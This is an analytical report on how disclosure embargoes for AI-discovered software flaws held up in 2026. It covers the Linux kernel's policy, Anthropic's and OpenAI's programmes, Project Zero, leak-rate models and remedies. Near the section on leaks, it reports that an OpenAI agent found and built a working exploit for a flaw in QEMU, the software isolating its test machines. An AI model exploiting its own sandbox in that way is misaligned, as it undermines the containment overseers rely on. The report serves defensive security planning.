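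The rule that bugs found by AI are treated as public was already in the documentation on 5 September, along with the ban on publishing reproducers and the limits of seven and 14 days. In December, *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ* ("They found a hole in Linux with AI"; Antipov, 2026) presented the rule as a change when it reported that Torvalds had merged an update by Tarreau shortly before a test version of Linux 7.4.

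Some of the reasons for the rule would justify handling many bugs in public even if duplicates were rare. Tarreau, who compared the flow of reports to standing under Niagara Falls, welcomed Torvalds's idea first of all because it would relieve the security team. Public lists have more people to check reports and write fixes. Distributors, whom nobody warned about Copy Fail, can also read these lists.

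### From duplicates to attackers

Duplicates come disproportionately from easy flaws, so a run of them is not enough to show that AI-found flaws in general are not secret. Suppose the kernel contains 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and two people search it separately. Each person has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each finds 59 flaws, about 25 of which the other also finds, so more than 40% of each person's findings are duplicates. But when one person finds a hard flaw, the chance that the other finds it too is only 1%.

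These numbers are invented, but Aisle's results show the same kind of difference between an easy flaw and a hard one. Herr and colleagues' study includes older figures from Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, that also show this difference. Bugcrowd received duplicates for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. A rule based on the average duplicate may be wrong for the hardest and most damaging flaws.

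Reporters who use the same model aren't independent. Two people who give it the same files and similar instructions are more like one person searching twice, so their duplicate reports don't show that someone using a different method would find the bug. Attackers could still find it if the model is available to everyone, because they can run it too. If only approved defenders can use the model, duplicates among them are much weaker evidence of what attackers can find.

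A duplicate report also does not show that a flaw has become public, since everyone whose duplicate reached the kernel's security list had chosen to report the bug privately. The Linux distributors' log gives a rough check on how often other finders publish. Over about 1,533 embargo-days in 2025 and 2026, it records no early end known to have come from independent discovery. That rules out, at the 95% level, a rate above about 0.2% a day, or 16% over 90 days. If independent discovery caused the one unexplained early end of an embargo on a software flaw, the limit rises to 0.3% a day. The log covers many kinds of software, and mostly the last days before publication, so the rate for AI-found kernel bugs could be higher.

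Tarreau thought criminals had probably been using such bugs, perhaps for weeks or months. He offered no evidence, though attackers have good reason to hide their traces.

Whether it is safer to handle a bug privately or publicly depends on how many people find it. If one finder in 50 is an attacker, there is a 6% chance of an attacker among three finders and a 45% chance among 30. Suppose also that a bug takes 14 days to fix when handled privately and three when handled publicly, and that any attacker among the finders knows about it from the start. With three finders, private handling exposes users to an attacker for an average of 0.8 days, compared with three days if the report is public. With 30 finders, private handling exposes them for an average of 6.4 days, so publishing is safer. The security team knows only about the finders who write to it, so it can't tell whether a bug has three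 finders or 30.

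## How AI discovery programmes disclosed their findings in 2026

The duplicates on the kernel's security list came from many people searching separately. In 2026 a few companies also ran searches that each turned up hundreds or thousands of flaws. Such a search creates many more secrets, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of people who know each one.

The risk of an embargo ending early depends on what the participants share. Dozens of organisations knew about Meltdown before it was public, and any of them could have leaked it. If an AI company finds 1,000 flaws in 1,000 products and tells each vendor only about the flaw in its own product, a careless vendor can expose only that flaw. Companies can also share a tool, with each running the same AI model on its own code and keeping the results to itself.

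In the earlier formula, *n* is the number of parties who know about a particular flaw. If a programme's 200 members share only a tool, *n* may be one, so the programme is not necessarily a large embargo.

### Project Glasswing's partners

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 initial partners used the model to scan their own code, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Tech Brew describes them as technology and finance companies, plus the Pentagon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a later expansion added 150 organisations. When Anthropic widened the programme in June, it declined to name the new members, Quartz (2026) reported, but said that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws between them.

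Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that the original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes a stricter rule, that each partner had to keep its findings to itself. Under that rule, unlike the one Quartz reports, partners could not have warned one another. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality.

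Anthropic relaxed Glasswing's terms in May. If they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure, partners may now share what they find with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, but they don't have to. A bank that finds a flaw in an image library can report it to the library's volunteers, warn 30 other banks as well, or do neither. Warning the other banks before a fix exists would create a shared secret like Meltdown's. But according to press descriptions of both versions of the terms, Anthropic doesn't tell partners about flaws in one another's products, so Glasswing's partners mainly share a tool.

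Outsiders can't follow most of what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find with AI. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws these companies find and quietly fix in their own software never reach Anthropic's public figures. A company that finds, fixes and ships everything itself doesn't need to agree an embargo with anyone, so many of the 10,000 flaws may never have been under one.

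### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the affected projects' maintainers. Each flaw is a separate secret, often shared by three parties instead of two because Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes an exception for mistakes found in many projects. For these, the company aims to notify everyone affected before publication, which would create one secret shared by a possibly very large group.

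Anthropic (2026) gave the following totals for 2 November on its public dashboard. "Disclosed" there means that Anthropic has reported the flaw privately to a maintainer, whether or not anyone has published it.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
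| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. In May, the dashboard had listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects, according to Coopersmith's post to the oss-security list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had passed on to maintainers. Some were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But the company acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Keeping these flaws secret does little good at this stage, because the maintainers who could fix them don't know about them.

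Anthropic's deadline for reports made in 2026 was 90 days. In June, VulnCheck complained that extensions and broad exceptions made the real deadline hard to work out. On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter limits in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *AI找漏洞太快* ("AI finds flaws too fast", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the old and new rules.

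| Rule | Reports made in 2026 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait for a reply before calling in a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |

According to 凤凰网's summary, Anthropic reasoned that a 90-day limit made sense only if flaws could stay private for a long time and two researchers seldom found the same one. AI has made repeat discovery more likely, and it can help maintainers write fixes sooner. Flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards may take longer to fix, so Anthropic will negotiate disclosure dates for those.

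Some high- and critical-severity reports had already passed the old 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing them. The company gave the maintainers another 30 days and plans to start publishing any flaws still unfixed from 1 January.

Secrecy can also outlast the deadline because Anthropic paces its reports. Before sending a project a large batch, it tries to agree on a rate that the maintainers can sustain. If it has 60 flaws for a project that can handle five a month, the last one waits 11 months before its deadline starts to run. Sending all 60 at once would start every deadline immediately, but the maintainers would probably miss most of them.

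### The ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report, without revealing what they are. Each entry contains a hash, a short string computed from a document. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each document follows a fixed format that includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the document's hash and a date. After that, the entry also shows the status, severity and date of discovery. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic then normally publishes the document too, so anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the ledger.

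A match between a document and its hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact document by the time the hash appeared. The date beside the hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

Attackers can learn very little from the ledger, since an unrevealed entry doesn't name the project. They also couldn't confirm a correct guess about the flaw, because they would have to reproduce Anthropic's description word for word. However, if a thief posted a stolen document online, anyone could use the hashes to check that it was genuine.

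### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity, writing for the security firm VulnCheck, used the ledger to argue in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Glasswing had achieved little. He counted 7,349 entries on 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that 1,654 were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The ledger marked 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, and 193 had not yet reached them. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared on 11 November.

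The dashboard for the same day shows 629 patched flaws, nearly three times Garrity's figure of 217. The ledger probably doesn't mark a flaw as fixed until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity also compares his figure with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no outside firm had reviewed. Of the flaws reported to maintainers, 4% were fixed by his count and 12% by Anthropic's.

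Both figures are low, though many of the reports may have been recent. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's entries between early September and 2 November. It updates the ledger in large batches, so an entry's date doesn't show when the maintainer received the report.

Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity read this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but duplicates among Anthropic's own findings aren't evidence of independent discovery.

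The duplicates do support his complaint about the burden on maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. By November it had cut its total for direct reports to 3,225, mainly because many of them described the same bugs. Some maintainers had therefore been sorting through duplicates.

He also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real. That rate excludes reports that skipped review by the outside firms, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix as real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives the status of 34 of them. Curl's developers had assessed 25 of those, rejecting 19 (76%) and confirming six as low-severity flaws. One project is a small sample, and curl's code may be unusually clean,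 but the result suggests that the 94.2% rate is a poor guide to the quality of the reports maintainers receive.

### OpenAI's kernel study

OpenAI's November study focused on one program, the Linux kernel. Its agents found 948 flaws for about $1.2 million, or $1,280 each, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*.

In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* ("OpenAI's AI agents found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel"), gagarin0 (2026) reports that the agents began by choosing 5,034 pieces of code that looked risky, totalling about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. The agents found 2,308 suspected flaws there, reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated test machines and built 1,169 working exploits. Some exploits relied on the same flaw, so there were 948 distinct flaws, and the agents wrote a patch for each.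 OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that people then checked every exploit and patch.

The other 93% of the kernel probably contains fewer such flaws per line, because the agents had picked the most promising code. The exploits also worked mainly on an ordinary desktop system. OpenNET reports that only 21 of them gave full control in the hardened environment Google uses for a hacking competition. The cost is falling quickly, though. In July a similar system with an older model had found 166 flaws for about $514,000, or $3,100 each.

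OpenAI sent the Linux kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, and planned to send the rest gradually after checking them. When the study ended, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux and were preparing fixes for 43 more. Another 299, which earlier reports described as a "third", were being discussed publicly, and the remaining 545 had no public trace.

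These counts include OpenAI's work as well as other people's, so some of the public discussion may have started with OpenAI's reports. The share of flaws that others had found independently could therefore be well below a third.

OpenAI is in effect keeping a separate secret for each flaw in the same project, and each secret may end as soon as the company reports the flaw. If OpenAI follows the kernel's rule against embargoes on AI-found bugs, nearly all the secrecy comes before the report, while the company is still checking its patches. Reporting the worst flaws first shortens that period for the flaws where delay is most dangerous, but maintainers then learn about hundreds of lesser flaws later than they could have.

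The study was part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. OpenAI says engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits also work on the programme. People outside both OpenAI and the affected project may therefore know about some findings before publication.

### Google's Project Zero

Project Zero, the Google team that reported Meltdown and Spectre, had a public disclosure policy long before it used AI. It reports each flaw to the vendor responsible, so vendors share a secret only when a flaw affects several of them, as Meltdown did. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the update before it published the details.

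On 13 November 2026, three days before Anthropic's announcement, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a new policy for the team. She wrote that AI had made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, would find the same bug. The team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each bug was really fixed or deserved extra time.

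Silvanovich also rejected the 30 days allowed for installing updates. She argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume they need no time at all. On that assumption, waiting to publish the details gives users a false sense of secrecy.

Anthropic kept the same wait but shortened it from 45 days to 30. Google's argument seems strongest for open-source projects, which make up most of Anthropic's public programme, because anyone can read their patches. But some public fixes go unnoticed, as Copy Fail's did for 28 days. A detailed write-up would have pointed attackers to it, so a short wait may still protect users when nothing else draws attention to a fix. It protects them less as more people use AI to read every patch.

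Google and Anthropic also differ in what they publish at the start. In its 2025 policy, Google's Project Zero began a trial of naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Downstream vendors can use this notice to prepare for a fix. Anthropic's ledger hides the project's name until the window closes, so downstream vendors get no warning from it.

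### The load on those who fix flaws

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft can write and test those fixes, then ship them together on one day. Many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, who do the same work in whatever time they have.

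The notices that curl's developers send to the Linux distributors' list grew from one flaw each in 2025 to the batch of 24 in October 2026. Each flaw was at first a secret between its finder and curl's developers, but after the notice at least 21 distributions had to keep it too. Flaws can be kept as separate secrets only until downstream vendors need to prepare the fixes. When they are sent as a batch, one misdirected email could expose all 24.

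By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and it knew of attacks using only two of those 442. Private vulnerability reports through GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, have reached record levels (Evans, 2026, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*).

Finders can reduce the load on maintainers by checking more before they report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot with six open-source projects in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports. Checking saves maintainers from having to reject false alarms, but it takes time, and Anthropic turned to direct reports partly because its reviewers couldn't keep up. Maintainers had still not acknowledged about 29% of the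 reports they received from Anthropic.

### Whether any findings leaked

Neither Anthropic's dashboard nor Poireault's account of VulnCheck's criticism mentions a leaked finding or the theft of unrevealed ledger documents. This is some evidence against a large public leak, because if someone had posted thousands of Anthropic's documents, hundreds of maintainers would have recognised their own private reports, and the hashes would have proved them genuine.

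Suppose half of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 800, stayed private until 2 November. They would add up to about 131,000 embargo-days, 85 times as many as the distributors' log recorded in two years. At the log's overall rate of 0.39% a day, about 510 of those embargo-days would have brought an early end. Each flaw can become public only once, so fewer than 510 flaws would have come out early, but they would still be a large share of the 800.

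The true rate could be far lower, because only two or three parties know about most of these flaws, and many have no public fix for outsiders to read. But some embargoes could also have ended early without being noticed. An outsider who sees a newly published flaw can't tell whether it is on the ledger, because the ledger hides the project's name. Anthropic can tell, and it may withdraw an entry if the flaw turns out to duplicate a known issue. Some of the 419 withdrawn entries could therefore be embargoes that ended early. Others are retractions, or entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. Outsiders can't tell which are which, because an entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only a hash and a date.

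A silent theft would leave even less trace, and it could be much worse than a leak by one maintainer. Each project knows only its own flaws, but the company that found them holds the whole collection, including those it hasn't reported yet. OpenAI's study offers a small example of how hard such a collection may be to contain. According to OpenNET, an agent testing a kernel flaw discovered another flaw in QEMU, the software that isolated the test machines, and the system went on to build a working exploit for it. OpenNET doesn't report that any findings escaped.

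Unauthorised use of a model is a separate danger. It would add another searcher, and so raise the rate of independent discovery for every flaw the model can find, though it wouldn't reveal what anyone else had found.

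## What the evidence predicts for thousands of flaws, and the ways to respond

By November 2026 Anthropic alone had sent open-source projects more than 5,000 reports of flaws, so 5,000 embargoes is a realistic number to plan for. In the 2026 log of the Linux distributors' list, an embargo in force had a 0.42% chance of ending early each day. At that rate, about 144 of 5,000 embargoes would end early if their planned length were seven days, 284 if it were 14 days, and 1,570 if it were 90.

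These estimates hold only if AI-found flaws behave like the reports on that list. For most AI-found flaws, fewer people know enough to leak them and there is no fix yet for outsiders to read, but the wait for a fix gives others more time to find them.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The rows based on CERT/CC's illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance per party assume a case lasts 90 days and include only leaks by participants. The last row includes only outsiders who find a flaw and make it public, at the rate RAND measured before AI systems could search for flaws on their own.

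| Assumption | 7 days | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log's 2026 rate, 0.42% a day | 144 | 284 | 1,570 |
| Lowest rate compatible with the log, 0.14% | 50 | 90 | 570 |
| Highest rate compatible with the log, 0.97% | 330 | 640 | 2,920 |
| 1.2% a day for two days, then 0.09%, as in the 2025 and 2026 logs | 141 | 172 | 490 |
| CERT/CC's example, 50 parties per flaw | 19 | 39 | 244 |
| CERT/CC's example, 3 parties per flaw | 1 | 2 | 15 |
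| RAND's rate for outside finders | 6 | 11 | 72 |

For 90-day embargoes, the estimated number that end early ranges from 15 to 2,920. In every row, more embargoes end early when they are longer, but the increase varies. Moving from seven days to 90 multiplies the number by about 11 if the risk is constant over time, but by less than four if most of the risk falls in the first two days.

The measured rate also leaves out the private period before a report reaches the list, which can be long. In the log, the embargo on the PHP flaws of October 2026 was due to last three days. But according to the PHP Foundation, the security firm Calif had reported the main flaw on 11 August, 72 days before the planned disclosure date.

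### How repair speed sets the number of secrets

The number of secrets that could leak on a given day depends on how fast flaws are found and fixed. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If AI systems find 50 flaws a day and each stays under embargo for 90 days, 4,500 flaws are secret at once.

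At a rate of 0.42% a day, about 19 of 4,500 embargoes would end early each day. That number would settle nearer 16, because early disclosures would reduce the number of flaws under embargo to about 3,750. If fixes took 14 days instead of 90 and AI systems kept finding flaws at the same rate, there would be 700 embargoes, and about three would end early each day.

A few slow repairs can account for most of the flaws that are secret at any time. Suppose 50 new flaws come in each day, and nine in ten take 10 days to fix while the tenth takes 300. The average wait is 39 days, so 1,950 flaws are secret at any time, and 1,500 of them are slow ones. Real backlogs do seem to be this uneven. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes them as bursty and heavy-tailed, meaning that some items wait far longer than most. Speeding up the typical repair may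 therefore reduce the number of secret flaws less than clearing the slowest cases would.

All of this assumes that repairs keep pace with discoveries. If people can fix only 30 of the 50 new flaws each day, the backlog grows by 20 a day and the wait for a fix keeps growing. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as this kind of queue and shows when the queue stays stable. In this model, once flaws are easy to find, security depends mainly on the capacity to fix them.

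It isn't clear how many projects have reached that point. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found little change in the time from report to fix. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. But developers had fixed only 506 (24%) of 2,118 findings in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme by November.

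Both results can be true, because Chrome has a large paid staff and many open-source projects don't. A median time to fix also leaves out reports that nobody has fixed yet, so it can stay steady while a backlog grows. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, notes that public data could also miss a shortage of people to fix flaws, because the shortage may mostly affect flaws that companies haven't disclosed.

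### When thousands of secrets fail together

Very different risks can produce the same average of 284 early ends. If 5,000 embargoes of 14 days fail independently, the number that end early will nearly always be between 250 and 320. If all 5,000 reports are instead in one bug tracker, and the only danger is a 5.7% chance that someone breaks into it, the average is still 284. But in that case there is a 94% chance that no embargo ends early, and otherwise all 5,000 do.

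The single tracker is more dangerous even though the average is the same. Maintainers who can fix 50 flaws a day could cope with 284 embargoes ending early over two weeks, or about 20 a day. If all 5,000 flaws came out at once, fixing them would take 100 days, and attackers could read about every one from the first day.

A separate embargo for each flaw prevents this only if nobody holds the whole collection, but the company that found the flaws does. A compromised contractor that checks reports for several projects could also expose every flaw it had access to, even if few parties knew about each one.

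Short embargoes limit the damage from a leak because they keep the number of secret reports small. From January to October 2026 the distributors' list received 139 reports, with embargoes due to last about seven days on average, so by Little's law members were keeping about three reports secret at a time. Someone who broke into a member's mailbox would have found many old reports, but few that were still secret. An AI company could keep its own stock of secret flaws small by searching no faster than maintainers can accept reports, though attackers might then find some of the remaining flaws first.

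European lawmakers faced a version of this problem when they wrote the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for most products that connect to a network. When attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must report it through a shared European platform within 24 hours, send an update within 72 hours and file a final report within two weeks. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) recounts that some companies and governments feared sensitive details would spread across Europe unnecessarily. As a compromise, the law lets national response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, but it defines these so loosely that Ruohonen and Timmers think most cases might qualify.

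The duty to report covers only flaws under attack, so the platform need not hold thousands of flaws still under embargo. But companies can report other flaws voluntarily, and a finder that did so in bulk would put them all in one place that attackers could target.

### How much harm an early end does

Attackers exploit very few flaws, but a count of embargoes that end early treats every flaw as equally dangerous. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that share applied here, they would exploit about four of the 284 flaws whose 14-day embargoes ended early, and about 22 of the 1,570 whose 90-day embargoes ended early.

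Those numbers may be too low, because a flaw that becomes public before its fix is more useful to an attacker than one published with a fix, and a broken embargo attracts attention. If attackers exploited ten times the usual share, they would exploit 220 of the 1,570. But at the usual share, they would eventually exploit about 70 of the 5,000 flaws even if every embargo held. For those flaws, ending the embargo early changes when the attacks begin and whether users can install a fix by then.

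Two events in PHP in autumn 2026 illustrate the difference. Fixes for the two flaws under embargo came out a day early, while some distributors were still packaging them. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. But the owners could install a fix and bring their sites back. Two days after the release, another serious PHP flaw became public. PHP's developers were still preparing its fix about four weeks later, on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

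Evidence on whether AI has made early publication more dangerous is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. *SoK* used the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known attack had not noticeably shortened. The catalogue requires reliable evidence of an attack, so it can miss stealthy attacks. Attackers may also be exploiting more flaws, but no sooner after each one is disclosed.

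### Comparing the responses

Some responses prevent early ends, and others reduce the harm they do.

| Response | Route it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only those who must write the fix | Participant leaks | Downstream vendors start late |
| Tell downstream vendors in stages | Some participant leaks | Someone must choose who hears first |
| Set short deadlines | All three, by leaving less time | Some flaws become public without a fix |
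| Have finders supply tested patches | All three, by speeding up repair | Maintainers must review unfamiliar code |
| Release fixes in scheduled batches | Inference from one vendor's early update | Finished fixes wait for the date |
| Fix in public without exploit details | Participant leaks, because there is no embargo | Skilled readers can attack before users update |
| Distribute fixes faster | None, but users are exposed for less time | Less testing or more frequent restarts |

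**Narrow and staged notice.** In CERT/CC's example, if three parties know about each of 5,000 flaws for 90 days, 15 flaws leak, compared with 244 if 50 parties know. A finder can't always keep the group that small. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed several large disclosures in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) and found that the list of vendors tends to grow. Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious code from human reviewers, began with 13 vendors and ended with 19. KRACK began with at least six and reached 84 by their count, while CERT/CC's list has 183.

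Staging keeps much of the benefit without leaving downstream vendors out altogether. If five parties know about a flaw for the first 76 days and 50 know for the last 14, then by CERT/CC's example about 60 of 5,000 flaws would leak. But somebody has to choose the early group, and CERT/CC asks what criteria a finder would use to tell one service provider and not another. It adds that the arrangements can become so complicated that a leak is certain and the parties "might as well go public".

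After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed criteria for who should get early notice of a flaw. Its plan, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, has five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then tell organisations that need a head start, such as a hosting provider that can test a temporary defence. Governments learn of the flaw next, and then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the release, responders help people install the fix. Whether an organisation gets early notice depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs and whether it can handle secret information. It receives only the details its job requires, and maintainers have the final say.

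The plan grew out of the PHP embargo, which ended early, so PHP is a fair test of what staging can do. OpenAI says it led a coalition that spent two months on the response, with Wiz and Cloudflare among the companies preparing protections. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation said close to 100 vendors were taking part by the end (quoted in Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). The secret got out two days before the planned date, after the group had grown.

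Partial leaks were enough to do damage. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw with an AI model and a basic prompt. The person who leaked the news on a forum four days later did not know of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers responded to the leak by bringing the release forward, and half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of an attack.

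Moussouris (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell* that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," and AI lets many more people use a hint to find a flaw. In a staged embargo, people still waiting to be told may need only the product's name to find the flaw themselves, so stages work best if nobody outside the current one knows that a flaw exists. This also weakens the case for announcing a date and a product in advance, unless the product is so large or so thoroughly searched that its name does little to help anyone find the flaw.

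A deadline doesn't by itself stop a flaw from becoming public before its fix. If a flaw needs 60 days of work and has a 90-day deadline, the chance that it becomes public before the fix is ready is 22% at the log's rate of early disclosure. With a 30-day deadline, it is certain to become public before the fix is ready. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes people work faster, or if attackers already know about the flaw and users would gain from a warning.

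Anthropic relies on both arguments for the shorter limits it will apply from January 2027. Chrome's record suggests that 30 days is tight even for a well-staffed project. More than half of the outside reports not credited to AI would miss that limit. More than half of the AI-credited reports would meet it, though those flaws may simply have been easier to fix. Anthropic's new limits exclude findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Such findings are a large part of what Anthropic sends.

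Anthropic tries to make the deadlines achievable by including a patch or a temporary defence with each report where it can. This directly shortens the waiting time in Little's law and reduces all three risks at once. It works best where writing the code is the slow part, which it wasn't for PHP. Signs of the main PHP flaw appeared in 2024, and the security team developed several fixes. Each risked breaking existing programs, opening a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many outside developers. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun moving to majority decisions.

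A supplied patch can also be wrong or incomplete, as Dirty Frag's were. Under OpenAI's plan, AI models would search each patch for ways around it and for similar flaws nearby. That might catch some mistakes before publication, but someone who knows the project still has to judge the results. At PHP, a person works on every patch, and the small team that does this work has also had to reject more than 100 reports since July because they were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

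**Batches and public fixes.** Releasing many fixes on a fixed date lets users plan and stops one vendor's update from exposing the others. But it delays finished fixes, by about 15 days on average with a monthly release and three and a half with a weekly one. If developers finish 50 fixes a day, the monthly schedule adds about 750 to the number of flaws being kept secret at any time, and the weekly schedule about 175. Large batches also used to give some protection, because attackers had to work out which fixes mattered. They give less if an AI system can examine every fix, and almost none in open-source projects that make each change in public before the release.

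The Linux kernel's developers fix AI-found bugs in public without publishing an exploit, which removes the embargo. If all 5,000 flaws were handled this way, no embargo would end early, but anyone could read each fix before most users had it. The number of early ends can therefore be a poor measure of safety. The policy makes most sense for flaws that many people can find, in software whose updates reach users quickly.

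**Faster distribution.** Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, moved to weekly kernel releases in September 2026. Canonical, the company behind it, had run a four-week cycle for ordinary updates and a two-week cycle for urgent security fixes. It now uses a single two-week cycle and starts a new one every week. According to *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026), Canonical takes a copy of the code on a cut-off date, spends the first week building it and checking that it runs, and spends the second testing it on certified hardware.

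A fix that just misses the cut-off waits another week, so delivery takes two to three weeks. Users who can't wait that long can install the kernel after its first week, before Canonical has finished testing it, at the risk that it breaks something. Both waits are long compared with Dirty Frag, where an outsider turned a public fix into an attack within two days.

Canonical therefore also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, if a safe one exists. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a workaround "buys the time needed" but doesn't replace the patch. Canonical did something similar in May, when it switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel to protect users against Copy Fail. It also started that security cycle early, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026), so it can change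 its timetable for a serious flaw.

Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes the change to rapid growth in AI-driven CVEs. AI is only part of the reason, because the kernel's developers now assign their own CVE numbers and give one to almost any bug that could affect a running system.

Faster distribution is the only one of these responses that helps however a flaw becomes public, including publication on the planned date. It also helps when attackers found the flaw long before anyone else. But it depends on users installing the updates, and with a new kernel every week, they have to decide each week about restarting their machines.

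### Where long embargoes still make sense

Some products can't be fixed quickly, however hard anyone works. A chip maker may need months to change and test microcode. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner, and a factory may be able to stop its control system only once a year. A deadline can't shorten these delays, so the usual argument for a strict one fails for these products.

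An embargo that will probably fail can still be worth attempting. Suppose a medical device takes 200 days to fix. Publishing after 30 days leaves its owners exposed to a publicly known flaw for 170 days. At the log's rate, a 200-day embargo has a 57% chance of ending early, but an embargo that fails usually lasts for part of the period, so the flaw is public without a fix for an average of 64 days.

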